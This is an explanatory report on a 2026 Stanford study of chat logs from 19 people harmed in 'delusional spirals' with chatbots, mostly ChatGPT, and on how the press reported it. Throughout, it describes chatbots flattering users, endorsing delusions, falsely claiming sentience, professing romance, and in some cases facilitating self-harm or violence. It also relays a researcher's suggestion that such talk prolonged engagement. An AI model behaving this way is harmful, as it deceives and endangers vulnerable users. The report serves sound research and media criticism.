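# Media and policy reception of the 2026 Stanford study of chatbot delusions and suicidal thinking

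## What did the Stanford study do, and what did it find?

"AI psychosis" is the popular name, not a medical diagnosis, for delusions or psychosis that appear alongside heavy use of AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. News reports of such cases multiplied in 2025. In a typical case, a person starts using a chatbot for an ordinary purpose, the conversations get longer and stranger, and the person comes to believe that they have made a great scientific discovery or that the chatbot is conscious. The worst cases ended in hospitalization or death. Lawsuits followed, but there was little evidence beyond individual stories, partly because the conversations were in private accounts.

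In March 2026 a Stanford-led team released *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta et al., 2026), an analysis of 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI system behind a chatbot.) The paper later appeared at FAccT 2026, a computer science conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Its percentages are fairly easy to misread without knowing how the team calculated them.

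Three terms recur. A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a user's false belief grows while the chatbot affirms and elaborates it. Stanford HAI's *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) describes a person putting forward a grandiose, paranoid or imaginary idea, the model responding with encouragement, and the exchange escalating without the pushback that a friend or therapist would normally give. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or elevate the user. The authors define a delusion, in terms that can be applied to a single message, as apparent belief in something physically impossible, logically impossible or extremely implausible by the standards of shared reality. The definition excludes fiction, jokes and widely held beliefs such as astrology and the common religions. The authors prefer the term "AI delusions", which names a symptom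 and leaves the diagnosis open.

### The authors and the 19 participants

Jared Moore, the first author, is a doctoral candidate in computer science at Stanford. Nick Haber, a senior author, is an assistant professor at Stanford's Graduate School of Education. The other twelve authors include researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Texas at Austin. The group that designed the labeling included a licensed psychiatrist. OpenAI and Google supplied credits for using their models, and OpenAI also made a gift to the project.

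Participants included people who answered the team's open survey and people referred by journalists. The project site, SPIRALS, still asks visitors whether they have had a harmful experience with a chatbot and invites them to share their transcripts. Some of the people journalists referred had already appeared in widely read news stories about chatbots and delusion. The study and the earlier press coverage therefore describe some of the same cases, and neither is fully independent confirmation of the other.

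Many participants came from the Human Line Project, a support group based in Quebec. Patriquin (2025), in *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI*, traced the group's origin to March 2025, when a relative of its founder, Etienne Brisson, entered a psychiatric hospital. The relative had spent weeks talking to a ChatGPT persona and believed it was sentient. Brisson sent questionnaires to more than 100 people who had posted about similar experiences, mostly on Reddit. By November 2025 the group had documented over 240 cases. It also connects people with lawyers, reporters and academics, and wants to force AI companies to change how their products behave. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the group had around 200 members in January 2026, including people recovering from delusional spirals and friends and relatives of people who had experienced them.

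The logs are real, but the team selected the 19 participants because they had been harmed, so the study cannot show how common such harm is among chatbot users. The sample probably also leaves out some kinds of harm, because people have to see their experience as harmful before they volunteer for a study like this one. Someone who still believes their chatbot is divine, for example, has little reason to sign up.

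The logs vary widely in length. One participant contributed 121,415 messages, close to a third of the total, and another contributed 125. Five people supplied a single conversation each. The median length of the 4,761 conversations was 14 messages, and the longest had 5,067. Few participants gave their age or gender.

ChatGPT conversations can branch, because a user can edit an earlier message or ask for a new reply, and the researchers kept only one branch of each. They also dropped hidden messages, such as system instructions and tool output, which the user never saw but which could still have influenced the replies. Software then replaced names, phone numbers and other identifying details with fake ones.

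### How the team labeled the messages

Nearly 400,000 messages were too many for a small team to read closely, so the researchers wrote 28 codes, each a label for one thing a message does, and had a language model apply them. Some codes cover only what users write and others only what the chatbot produces. Six fall under sycophancy: restating the user's ideas, praising them, explaining away contrary evidence, reporting that other people admire the user, attributing grand significance to the user or the conversation, and claiming a unique bond. Other codes cover delusional content, romantic or friendly attachment, the user's mental health, and talk of suicide or violence.

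A model from Google's Gemini family labeled the messages, one message and one code at a time. It received the target message, the three messages before it and a description of the code. It had to write a short rationale, quote the words that supported its answer, and give a score from 0 (clearly absent) to 10 (unmistakable). A cutoff turned each score into a yes or a no. The cutoff was 7 for most codes and 9 for the rest, including every code about suicide or violence.

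To check the results, the authors took ten messages the model had flagged for each code and ten picked at random for each, 560 in all. Three authors judged each message without seeing the model's answer. The model matched the majority verdict 77.9% of the time.

Raw agreement can overstate a labeler's accuracy, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Researchers therefore report kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* gives the formula as κ = (Pa − Pc) / (1 − Pc), where Pa is the observed agreement and Pc is the agreement expected by chance. In the Stanford check, the model labeled 299 of the 560 messages "yes" and the human majority labeled 191 "yes". At those rates, chance alone would produce agreement on about 48.9% of messages, so kappa is (0.779 − 0.489)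 / (1 − 0.489), or about .57. The published figure is .566. Kappa among the human judges was .613.

The authors call this moderate to substantial agreement, which is a common reading. Under McHugh's stricter categories, .566 counts as "weak" and .613 as "moderate". *Evaluating inter-rater reliability* presents these categories as better suited to critical settings such as clinical laboratories. The human figure also matters, because if three people who helped write the codebook often disagree about whether a message is delusional, no model will settle the question.

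The model's errors were mostly false positives, which matters for anyone quoting the percentages. It missed only 8 of the 191 messages that the humans marked, but it flagged 116 that the human majority rejected. Among the 280 random messages, it flagged 49 and the humans flagged 25. These numbers are small and pool all 28 codes, so they cannot be used to correct any single result, but they suggest that many of the study's rates are too high. The authors recommend the tool only for broad statistics or as a first filter before human review.

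Reliability also varies a lot by code. The human majority agreed with the model in 13 of the 14 cases where it flagged a chatbot message as claiming sentience, but in only 4 of the 13 where it flagged one as attributing grand significance to the user. The finding that 37.5% of chatbot messages attributed such significance is therefore weakly supported.

### What the conversations contained

The authors found delusional thinking in 15.5% of user messages. In a check of the model's labels, human judges agreed with 8 of the 12 messages it had flagged as delusional. The chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient in 21.2% of its messages, and the labels behind that figure are much more reliable.

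Both figures are averages of the participants' individual rates, so the person with 125 messages counts as much as the person with 121,415. Pooling all the messages gives slightly different results. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the same 19 people, reports 27,677 delusional messages among roughly 181,000 from users, or 15.3%. The pooled rate of sentience claims is about 24%. The averages describe a typical participant's log, while the pooled rates describe the messages as a whole.

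Mehta and colleagues also found that 28.6% of the chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion, nearly twice the users' rate. By the paper's headline count, more than 70% of chatbot messages were sycophantic.

In nine of the 19 logs, the delusions involved new pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and in nine they involved the belief that the AI was conscious. In six, the user developed rituals, often a special message meant to preserve "their" chatbot between sessions. Four users believed they had supernatural powers. One came to believe, based on a chatbot's mistaken explanation of physics, that they had found a way to see into the future, and decided to notify space agencies. Another user, who was writing a screenplay, had the chatbot play a recurring character and developed romantic feelings for it after it produced love letters.

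In *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through a delusional spiral. Many had first used a chatbot for practical or creative work, and only later drifted toward emotional support, role-play or intense collaboration on a large theory.

All 19 participants wrote to the chatbot as if it were sentient, and all expressed friendship or romantic interest. After a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would do the same within the next three messages were 7.4 times the baseline, and the odds that it would claim sentience were 3.9 times the baseline. Some of this increase surely reflects clustering, because romantic messages come in long runs and one predicts another regardless of who wrote it.

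Romance and claims of sentience also went with longer conversations. For each code, the authors fitted a regression to every message in which that code could occur:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (code present) + β₂ × (fraction of conversation elapsed) + error

The term β₁ measures how much longer the rest of a conversation tends to run after a message with the code than after a message without it at the same relative point. After messages expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the remainder was more than twice as long on average. Messages in which the chatbot claimed sentience also predicted a longer remainder. The regression cannot show whether the chatbot's affection kept people talking or whether people already deeply attached to a chatbot both wrote love messages and stayed for hours. The authors acknowledge that these topics could promote heavy use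 or result from it.

### Suicidal thoughts and the replies

Because the stakes were high, two of the researchers read every message the model had flagged as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged for suicidal thoughts or self-harm and 82 of the 133 flagged for violence toward others. The paper gives conflicting figures for how often chatbots encouraged violence.

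The 69 messages came mostly from a few logs, and only three of the 19 participants had five or more. The count may be too low because the review covered only messages that the model had flagged, and an automated labeler can miss the euphemisms people often use for suicide.

For each of the 69 cases, the researchers checked whether a given type of chatbot response occurred at least once in the next three messages. In an ordinary back-and-forth, those are two chatbot replies with a user message between them. The 66.2% in the table below means that in about two thirds of cases, at least one of the next couple of replies acknowledged the user's pain, not that two thirds of all replies did. One case can count in several rows, so the rows add up to more than 100%.

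| Chatbot response within the next three messages | Published rate | Approximate cases out of 69 | Flags upheld by human judges in the accuracy check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the painful feelings | 66.2% | 47 | 5 of 10 |
| Discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help | 56.4% | 40 | 7 of 10 |
| Encouraged or facilitated self-harm | 9.9% | 7 | 3 of 10 |

The case counts are calculated back from the published percentages. The authors applied a mild statistical adjustment to those percentages, equivalent to adding two imaginary cases at each code's usual rate, which puts them up to two percentage points below the raw proportions.

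The last row is the most alarming and the least reliable. It rests on about seven cases, and the researchers did not review the chatbots' replies by hand as they did the users' messages. In the accuracy check, the majority of human reviewers rejected seven of the ten messages that the model had flagged as facilitating self-harm. One of the rejected messages was a mystical passage about resurrection with no clear connection to the user's own death. A flag straight after a suicidal message is more likely to be right than one elsewhere in the logs, so some of the cases in the last row are probably genuine, but "one in ten" is much too precise.

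In roughly 29 of the 69 cases, neither of the chatbot's next two replies discouraged self-harm or directed the user to help. When the model's coding of these replies was checked, every error was a case where it had marked discouragement that human judges did not see. The true rate of discouragement was therefore, if anything, below 56.4%. Clinicians regard open discussion of suicidal thoughts as potentially helpful, so acknowledging a user's feelings is not a failure, but doing so without any attempt to discourage self-harm is worrying. One participant died by suicide.

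### What the logs cannot show

The researchers did not apply their 28 codes to a comparison group of people who used chatbots just as heavily and came to no harm. Praise or encouragement appeared in about 65% of chatbot messages in these logs, but it may be just as frequent when people ask for help with a cover letter. The authors acknowledge that several of their codes capture behavior that also occurs in conversations without delusions. They write that the inventory describes what happened to these participants and cannot distinguish delusional logs from ordinary ones.

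The researchers had no diagnoses or clinical outcomes for the participants. A message labeled delusional is one that met a written definition. The logs often cover only part of a person's chatbot use, and they contain nothing about the rest of that person's life, such as sleep, drugs, earlier illness or a divorce. Above all, the researchers say that their results are correlations and that showing particular chatbot messages cause harm would take other kinds of research.

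Overlapping teams learned somewhat more from the same logs in two later papers. In one, Mehta and colleagues examined how far users and chatbots influenced each other's delusional messages. They built a statistical model in which each delusional message, from either side, raises the odds of later ones by an amount that fades over time. This model fitted the logs far better than a version in which chatbot messages had no effect on the user. Users had a strong effect on the chatbot that faded within a turn or so, while the chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first but lasted longer. The largest accumulated effect was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its own later ones, which means that the chatbot tended to keep a delusion going once it had entered the conversation. This evidence from timing makes it harder to argue that the chatbots only echoed their users, but an outside event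 that worsened a person's state over a few days could produce part of the same pattern.

Researchers could experiment on the chatbots because rerunning a model doesn't harm anyone. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed stretches of conversation from 18 of the participants to newer models and scored the new replies with 16 of the original codes. Every model did better than the chatbots in the original logs on delusional content, sycophancy, attachment and the facilitation of harm. Some improvement was inevitable because the researchers had picked those stretches for their bad replies. Conversation length also affected the replies. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with the short history and 41.1% of the time with 350 earlier messages added before it.

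## How did the story spread in March and April 2026?

The Financial Times broke the story on March 18, 2026, with an article by Cristina Criddle headlined "AI chatbots often validate delusions and suicidal thoughts, study finds". The date and author come from SPIRALS's *Media*, the research team's list of its press coverage. By March 25, at least eight other outlets in India, Canada and the United States had written about the study.

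Most of the early reports drew on either the FT article or a plain-language summary that Moore and colleagues posted on the project's website. The figures in a report usually show which one it used. Reports that followed the FT put delusional thinking at about 15% of user messages and mention "nearly 5,000" conversations. Reports that used the summary say that nearly half of all messages showed signs of delusion, a broader count covering both sides of the conversation. They tend to give the exact totals of 391,562 messages and 4,761 conversations.

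### The Financial Times and its rewrites

Business Standard, an Indian business newspaper, published the earliest known follow-up. Its site timestamped the article 4:49 p.m. Indian time, or 11:19 a.m. in London, so the FT's story was out by then. Rimjhim Singh did no interviews for the article, *AI chatbots may mirror users' delusions in conversations, shows study*, and was open about this, citing "the news report" throughout. The FT keeps most of its articles behind a paywall, so rewrites like this one probably reached many people who never saw the original.

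Singh's version also indicates what the FT reported. Chatbots supported or validated users in nearly two thirds of their replies, and in nearly 38% they suggested that the user had special importance or ability. The researchers had obtained the logs from users because AI companies rarely share such data. In a statement to the FT, OpenAI objected that the participants were a small group selected because they had reported harm. As background, Singh mentioned a December letter in which the attorneys general of 42 US states warned AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The letter came three months before the study and was not prompted by it, though someone reading quickly could easily connect the two.

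The New York Post ran a story the same day, *Chatbots fueling delusions, self-harm and unhealthy emotional attachments in users* (2026), and credited the FT with the first report. The blog Awesome Capital reposted the Post's story on March 19. The Post and Singh both use the phrase "more than 391,000 messages across nearly 5,000 conversations," which suggests that both took it from the FT.

The Post's reporter had evidently looked at the paper too, because the story quotes at length from the chat logs, including users' declarations of love, one user's claim to be a god, and a reply in which a chatbot went along with a user's talk of killing. None of this is in Singh's account. The Post also asked two outside clinicians for comment. Jonathan Alpert, a psychotherapist with a book about to come out, said that a good therapist carefully challenges delusions and that chatbots often do the opposite.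 Carole Lieberman, a forensic psychiatrist, said that chatbots "will be the death of our humanity". Their quotes made the story more alarming but added no evidence, since both were talking about chatbots in general and nothing in the story indicates that either had treated a participant or examined the logs.

The worst rewrite appeared by March 25 on DevX, a technology site. *AI Chatbots Are Agreeing With Users Who Express Suicidal Thoughts* credits the FT but never mentions Stanford or the 19 participants. It attributes the findings to researchers "across multiple institutions" who "tested how leading AI chatbots respond" to people in crisis. The Stanford team had read old conversations from people who came forward because they had been harmed, and had run no such test. Unlike a test of leading chatbots, those conversations can't indicate how the products treat people in distress generally.

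Later on March 18, a user called 1vuio0pswjnm7 also posted the FT article, under the FT's headline, to Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The post drew about a dozen comments, which suggests that Hacker News played a minor part in spreading the story. None of the comments discussed how the researchers had chosen the participants or labeled the messages. One person recommended changing ChatGPT's personality settings to make it less warm, another blamed the use of human ratings to train models, and a third compared chatbots to mirrors.

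### Reporters who interviewed the researchers

On March 19, the US business magazine Entrepreneur published *Stanford Researchers Analyzed 391,562 AI Chatbot Messages. What They Found Is Disturbing* (Small, 2026), which condensed the team's summary into three short paragraphs. Jonathan Small quoted nobody. He began with flattery and delusions, then covered violence and self-harm, and ended with the team's proposal that chatbots should not be allowed to call themselves sentient or express romantic interest.

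The Logic, a Canadian business and technology site, published a fuller story that day. Martin Patriquin (2026) interviewed Jared Moore and Etienne Brisson, the founder of the Human Line Project, for *AI chatbots often encourage delusions and self-harm, study finds*. He had profiled Brisson the previous November. Brisson told him that the group had referred 12 of the study's 19 cases, probably the most useful fact any reporter added to the paper.

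Moore told The Logic that conversations lasted longer after a chatbot claimed to have feelings, and that "you begin to think the chatbots have sort of discovered the strategy" of raising such topics to keep people talking. His suggestion goes well beyond the paper, which found only a correlation between such claims and longer conversations.

Patriquin also gave more prominence to legal liability than the other early reporters did. A box of talking points near the top included a mention of lawsuits against AI companies over alleged harms. Further down, he described seven cases filed against OpenAI in California in November 2025 and a more recent one in British Columbia. In that case, the mother of a victim of the February shootings in Tumbler Ridge alleged that ChatGPT had helped the shooter plan the attack. Patriquin included these cases as context. None relied on the study, which did not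 yet exist when the California plaintiffs sued.

On March 20, the technology site Futurism published *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Maggie Harrison Dupré, who had covered Moore's earlier research on therapy chatbots in June 2025, interviewed him again. He explained that the earlier study had used simulated users, so the natural next step was to get real people's conversations. Harrison Dupré quoted the team's written summary and compared its findings with a case from Futurism's reporting, in which Meta's chatbot told a man that their relationship had "unlocked" a new reality.

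Moore also told Harrison Dupré that conversations about suicide or violence were "edge cases" among the participants, although he called the chatbots' failures in them "obviously concerning". The researchers confirmed suicidal or violent thoughts in fewer than one in a thousand of the users' messages, which is consistent with his description. Rare failures can still matter most. But someone who had read only the FT's headline, or the opening of the Post's story, could reasonably have pictured 19 people talking constantly about killing themselves, when most of the logs consist of grand theories, mutual affection and praise.

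Databases and news aggregators also picked up the story. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that collects news reports of harm involving AI. Its entry for March 20, *Stanford Study Finds AI Chatbots Encouraged Self-Harm and Reinforced Delusions* (2026), consists largely of text marked as AI-generated, with a disclaimer that it should not be treated as the OECD's official view. The entry classifies the study as an "AI Incident", on the grounds that chatbot use had led to injury and death. This is an odd classification for a research paper. Some of the 19 participants had already appeared in the press, so anyone who counts the monitor's entries risks counting the same person's harm twice.

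The aggregator Particle.news published a more careful summary, *Stanford Study Maps How Chatbots Reinforce Delusions and Risky Behavior*. It says near the top that the researchers had not shown that AI triggers psychosis. It also notes that the data came from logs supplied by users, and it presents the study alongside a review in Lancet Psychiatry.

### Commentary, and Stanford's own articles

After the first few days, writers mostly used the study to make their own arguments. O'Donnell (2026) discussed the problem of causation in *The hardest question to answer about AI-fueled delusions*, published in MIT Technology Review on March 23. Two days later, the Forbes columnist Lance Eliot published a piece with a headline about "vital clues" to how people and AI "go off the rails together".

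Psychiatrist Marlynn Wei worked directly from the Stanford preprint for her March 30 Psychology Today column, *When AI Feels Real* (2026), which the aggregator QOSHE also carried. The column is about romance and apparent sentience, and mentions suicide and violence only later. Wei told readers that nobody had established a causal link between chatbots and delusions, and called the study "an early signal from a small, self-selected sample". She also related the findings to her own theory of "drift", from a preprint she had posted in February. According to Wei, a long conversation can make the chatbot less reliable and the user's judgment less independent at the same time. The Stanford data are compatible with that idea, but the researchers did not set out to test it.

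The Observer, a British Sunday newspaper, published a long investigation by Patricia Clarke on April 17. The team lists it among its coverage, although it is barely about the study. The version republished by the Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that funds journalism, as *AI Psychosis* (2026), gives none of the paper's figures and quotes Moore once, describing delusional spirals and suicides as the tip of an iceberg. The investigation opens with Jim, a 51-year-old sign-maker from the west of England who came to believe that xAI's chatbot Grok was alive. Doctors detained him in a psychiatric unit in April 2025. Clarke's main argument is about product design and who should be held responsible for it. She identified at least 26 lawsuits and reported cases alleging death or serious psychiatric harm. She relied for evidence of how chatbots behave on Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher in New York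 who had tested five models with a simulated user whose delusions worsened.

The project's website makes the study's press coverage look larger than it was. The SPIRALS home page lists seven publications that the group's work "has appeared in", including The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Economist. On the group's dated list, only two of the seven, the FT and Forbes, have an article from after the study's release. The other five published theirs in 2025, when the team was attracting attention for its work on therapy chatbots. Of the 24 articles on the list, 19 date from 2025. The list also omits some coverage of the study, including The Logic's article and Futurism's second one.

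Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) published an article by Andrew Myers about the paper on April 20, more than a month after the FT's. HAI had partly funded the research, as the article acknowledges at the end. Myers quoted Moore and the senior author, Nick Haber, and discussed remedies at length. Developers could test how readily their models feed a delusional spiral and add filters to detect one. Lawmakers could treat the problem as a public health issue, with clear rules for when a user shows signs of self-harm or violence. Moore told HAI that the problem was less "the evil AI" than a mismatch between what developers had trained chatbots to be and how people use them.

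The article contains no percentages and omits every statistic that the newspapers had repeated. It also gives the impression that the researchers studied 19 conversations, when they studied 19 people. The university's main news site then reran the text under a new headline, *When AI relationships trigger ‘delusional spirals’*, with a short summary at the top.

All the coverage found from these two months is in English. One search in French and one in German turned up only English pages, which is weak evidence that nothing was published in those languages. Whether there was coverage in Spanish, Chinese or other languages remains an open question. The lack of French reports is a little surprising, because the group that supplied most of the participants is based in Quebec.

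### The Human Line Project as a source

By Brisson's count, the Human Line Project supplied nearly two thirds of the study's participants. Its share of the messages could be quite different, since one participant wrote almost a third of them. Reporters then asked Brisson about the results. "We aren't at all surprised," he told Patriquin. In a statement to Harrison Dupré, he said the findings were consistent with the 350 cases people had submitted to his group.

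Both reporters disclosed that the group had provided many of the logs. But the group's agreement with the study means very little, because if a support group refers most of the people in a study, their cases will naturally resemble the group's. A reporter who wanted an independent opinion needed someone who had seen different patients, such as a psychiatrist who treats psychosis and could say how often chatbots come up.

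The coverage also included the group's own figures. Patriquin wrote on March 19 that it had helped treat 357 people. Futurism published Brisson's figure of 350 submitted cases the next day. By mid-April, the Pulitzer Center's version of the Observer investigation gave a figure of 376 "self-reported cases of psychiatric emergencies". The totals are close, so all three writers were presumably describing the same growing set of cases. But receiving treatment, submitting a case and having a psychiatric emergency are different things. None of the articles describes an outside check on the cases.

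Press coverage in turn brings people to the group, as it did with Jim. Several months after leaving the hospital, he came across an article about Brisson. Until then he had wondered whether his breakdown was a freak event connected with his troubled past. Brisson told him that there were hundreds of others, and when Jim told his mental health worker this, the worker agreed that his experience fitted the pattern. Jim then became the central figure in another article. The group also introduces people to researchers.

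The cases are still real. Jim was in a psychiatric unit months before he had heard of the Human Line Project, and the Stanford logs record what people typed at the time, before anyone had offered them a theory about it. But the group's case count overlaps with both the study and the news stories, which also overlap with each other. People who have talked to the same group may also come to describe their experiences in similar terms, which is a reason to trust the logs more than later interviews.

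### What the headlines claimed

Headlines matter more than usual here because many people will have seen nothing else, and the verb often carries a claim about cause. (Editors usually write headlines, so the reporters may not have chosen these words.)

| Date | Author and outlet | Headline wording | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 18 | Criddle, Financial Times | "validate" | Delusions and suicidal thoughts |
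| March 18 | Singh, Business Standard | "may mirror" | Agreement with delusional beliefs |
| March 18 | New York Post | "fueling" | Delusions and emotional attachment |
| March 19 | Small, Entrepreneur | "disturbing" | Flattery and delusions |
| March 19 | Patriquin, The Logic | "encourage" | Delusions, with lawsuits as context |
| March 20 | Harrison Dupré, Futurism | "alarming patterns" | Reinforcement of delusions |
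| March 23 | O'Donnell, MIT Technology Review | "AI-fueled" | Causation |
| March 25 | Eliot, Forbes | "go off the rails together" | User and chatbot jointly |
| March 30 | Wei, Psychology Today | "feels real" | Romance and sentience |
| April 17 | Clarke, The Observer | "crisis" | One man's breakdown, product design |
| April 20 | Myers, Stanford HAI | "what to do about them" | Remedies |
| April | Myers, Stanford University | "trigger" | The same article as HAI's |

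"Mirror" is the mildest of the verbs, and probably too mild, because it implies that the chatbot only reflected the user's own delusion. Chatbots in these logs often added to a delusion, for instance by telling users that their ideas had enormous implications, and Singh also writes that chatbots may strengthen such beliefs.

"Validate" is closest to what the researchers labeled, at least for delusions. It works less well for suicidal thoughts. Therapists use the word to mean acknowledging that someone's pain is real, which can help, but most readers of the FT's headline would have taken it to mean approving of suicide. The study's count, which is not very reliable, found replies that encouraged self-harm in only about one case in ten.

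The Logic's headline has the same problem, but worse, because it says that chatbots "often encourage" self-harm. The rate of encouragement is alarming, but it isn't "often". Patriquin's article doesn't support the headline either, since the figure it gives on self-harm is the 56% of cases in which chatbots discouraged it or offered outside help.

None of these headlines mentions violence. That is odd because, according to the team's summary, chatbots encouraged violent thoughts in a third of cases, more than three times the rate for self-harm. Perhaps editors saw suicide as the more familiar danger after a year of lawsuits about it.

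"Fuel" and "trigger" both imply causation, but the researchers had written that their results were correlations. "Trigger" is stronger because it implies that the spiral would not otherwise have started. Stanford's own news site was the only outlet on the list to use it in a headline. Moore was fairly careful when he spoke to Futurism, saying that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" the spirals.

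## Which chatbots did the study name, and why did reports differ?

Most of the messages in the Stanford study came from conversations with ChatGPT, and the paper breaks them down by model. Yet Small wrote in Entrepreneur that the study "did not specify which chatbot platforms were involved". A day later, Harrison Dupré reported in Futurism that the participants had used "primarily OpenAI's ChatGPT".

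Small was wrong, but the mistake is easy to understand. The paper's title refers only to "Human-LLM Chat Logs", and neither the abstract nor the summary by Moore and colleagues that Small relied on names a product. In a short description of the participants at the start of the results, Moore and colleagues report that 81.0% of chats were with GPT-4o and 11.8% with GPT-5. Both are OpenAI models that write the replies people get in ChatGPT. The paper also mentions Claude, Character.AI and Replika, but only in the background on company policies and earlier research.

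The same paragraph adds that the team could not estimate which model nine of the participants had used. At first sight, this is hard to reconcile with the percentages, which account for almost 93% of the chats, because those nine were nearly half the participants.

### What the 81% covers

ChatGPT users can export their history as a data file that records which model wrote each reply. Ten participants supplied that file. An eleventh sent a web-page version, and the authors list a model for that log too. The other eight sent PDFs or Word documents, for which the paper gives no model at all. Sorting the 19 logs by the model that appears most often in each gives the following:

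| Main model in the log | Participants | Messages in those logs | Share of all messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 | 343,776 | 87.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 25,197 | 6.4% |
| Not identified | 8 | 22,589 | 5.8% |

The unidentified logs are mostly short. Five are the single conversations mentioned earlier, and the longest has 8,927 messages. This largely explains how eight of the 19 participants can account for only a small share of the messages.

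The published percentages leave those eight logs out. In their table of participants, Moore and colleagues define each person's model share as a percentage of the messages that carry a model tag, and the arithmetic indicates that they calculated the overall 81.0% the same way. Multiplying the length of each identified log by its GPT-4o share and adding the results gives between 80.6% and 82.6% of the messages in the eleven logs. This is a range because the paper gives only the GPT-5 share for the person who mainly used GPT-5. The same total is at most 78% of all 391,562 messages, so Moore and colleagues must have used the smaller denominator.

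The missing logs could not change the result much. GPT-4o's share of the whole collection would be about 76% if none of the messages in those logs came from it, and about 82% if all of them did.

The mismatch between "nine" in the text and eight in the table is probably a counting inconsistency. Nine logs were not in ChatGPT's data format, and the researchers may have counted the web-page log among the unknowns in one place but not the other. They also don't name the models behind the remaining 7.2% of tagged messages. These were presumably other OpenAI models, since the tags came from ChatGPT's own files.

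Most of the messages came from ChatGPT, but the evidence that most of the people used GPT-4o is weaker. Harrison Dupré reported that the "vast majority of chat logs" belonged to users who had spiraled with that model. The table supports this for 10 of the 19 logs, a bare majority, and is inconclusive for eight more. She seems to have mistaken a share of messages for a share of people, which is easy to do because the paper uses the word "chats".

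The difference also affects the study's best-known figures, most of which are averages across participants. In the average of 21.2% for chatbot messages that claimed sentience, the eight unidentified logs have 42% of the weight but less than 6% of the messages. The data therefore do not support the statement that ChatGPT claimed to be sentient in 21.2% of its messages. The pooled rate of about 24% is much closer to a figure for ChatGPT because most of the messages come from the long, identified logs.

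*DelusionEval*, a later paper by Moore and colleagues, could add to the confusion. It describes the same collection as 89.5% GPT-4o and 10.5% GPT-5, out of 174,636 chatbot messages. The full collection has roughly 210,000 chatbot messages, including some from other models and unidentified logs, so these percentages evidently cover only the messages tagged as one of the two models. *DelusionEval* gives a fuller breakdown of the excerpts used in its test: about 64% GPT-4o, 26% unknown, 8% GPT-5 or its successor GPT-5.1, and 2% other models. The unknown share is larger there because the team chose excerpts for the behavior they contained, and the short logs contributed more than their length would suggest.

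### How the name reached readers

Whether a report mentioned ChatGPT depended largely on what its writer had read and whom they had spoken to.

| Report | Apparent sources | How it identified the chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Singh, Business Standard | Financial Times | ChatGPT, mostly GPT-4o and some GPT-5 |
| Small, Entrepreneur | Team's summary | Platforms not specified |
| Patriquin, The Logic | Team's figures, interviews | "Chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT" |
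| Harrison Dupré, Futurism | Full paper, summary, interview | "Primarily" ChatGPT, mostly GPT-4o |
| OECD incident entry | News coverage | "AI chatbots, including ChatGPT" |
| Stanford HAI | Paper, interviews | No product |
| Stanford University | Stanford HAI's article | No product |

Singh could get this right without reading the paper because the Financial Times had evidently read past the abstract. She also noted that OpenAI had discontinued GPT-4o the month before, which helped readers who could otherwise have assumed that the findings described the model ChatGPT was running in March. The New York Post's story, which Awesome Capital reposted, also mentions ChatGPT and OpenAI, but in its background on other cases. A search for "ChatGPT" would count it with Singh's article, though the Post's mention is not about the study.

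Harrison Dupré's article in Futurism shows clear signs that she had read the full paper. She linked to it, and her remark that GPT-5 continued "to exhibit sycophancy and delusions" uses wording from the results section that does not appear in the team's summary. She also reported the researchers' warning that they had too little data to compare models.

Patriquin's source for naming ChatGPT is less clear. His percentages match the summary, but the summary names no product, so he must have learned about ChatGPT some other way. Moore or Brisson may have told him, and ChatGPT had already featured in his profile of Brisson. A reporter who names a product knows which company to ask for comment. Patriquin asked OpenAI, which had not replied by the time he published. Small's article names no product and includes no company response.

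The name in the OECD entry most likely came from a news story. The entry has the same date as Futurism's article, and its AI-generated explanation mentions "family dissolution", which resembles a list of harms that Harrison Dupré had compiled from other reporting. If Futurism was the source, its "primarily" became "including" in the entry. "Including ChatGPT" suggests that the researchers looked at a range of products, but they identified no product from any company other than OpenAI.

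Stanford HAI's own article, by Andrew Myers, is the exception to the pattern. It refers throughout to chatbots, models and AI, although Myers had access to the authors and could easily have found the breakdown by product. A simpler explanation than OpenAI's support for the project, which a suspicious reader might connect with the omission, is that Myers was leaving out detail, since he omitted the statistics too. The summary box that Stanford University added uses the same general terms.

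The researchers also encouraged the general wording. In their discussion, Moore and colleagues write that "Chatbots are highly sycophantic" without reminding readers that they had mostly observed one product, and they address their recommendations to the whole industry. Writers who simply said "chatbots" were following the researchers' own usage. Small, however, mistakenly turned an omission in a summary into a claim about the study.

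### Naming ChatGPT and comparing it with rivals

Reports that refer to chatbots in general extend the finding to products that the study hardly sampled. A regular user of Replika or Claude could reasonably conclude from Small's article that the researchers had examined many services and found the same faults in all of them. Those services may well have the same faults, but the 19 logs can't establish that.

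Naming ChatGPT is more accurate, but it invites a different mistake. People tend to hear a named product as a singled-out product. If a newspaper reports that 19 people were harmed and most of the messages came from ChatGPT, it is natural to infer that ChatGPT is more dangerous than its competitors. Testing that would require something like the following ratio:

relative risk = (harmed ChatGPT users / all ChatGPT users) ÷ (harmed users of a rival / all users of that rival)

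The study gives an incomplete count for the first of these four quantities and no data on the other three. If ChatGPT accounted for 85% of all long, personal chatbot conversations and every product were equally risky, ChatGPT would also account for about 85% of the harmful ones.

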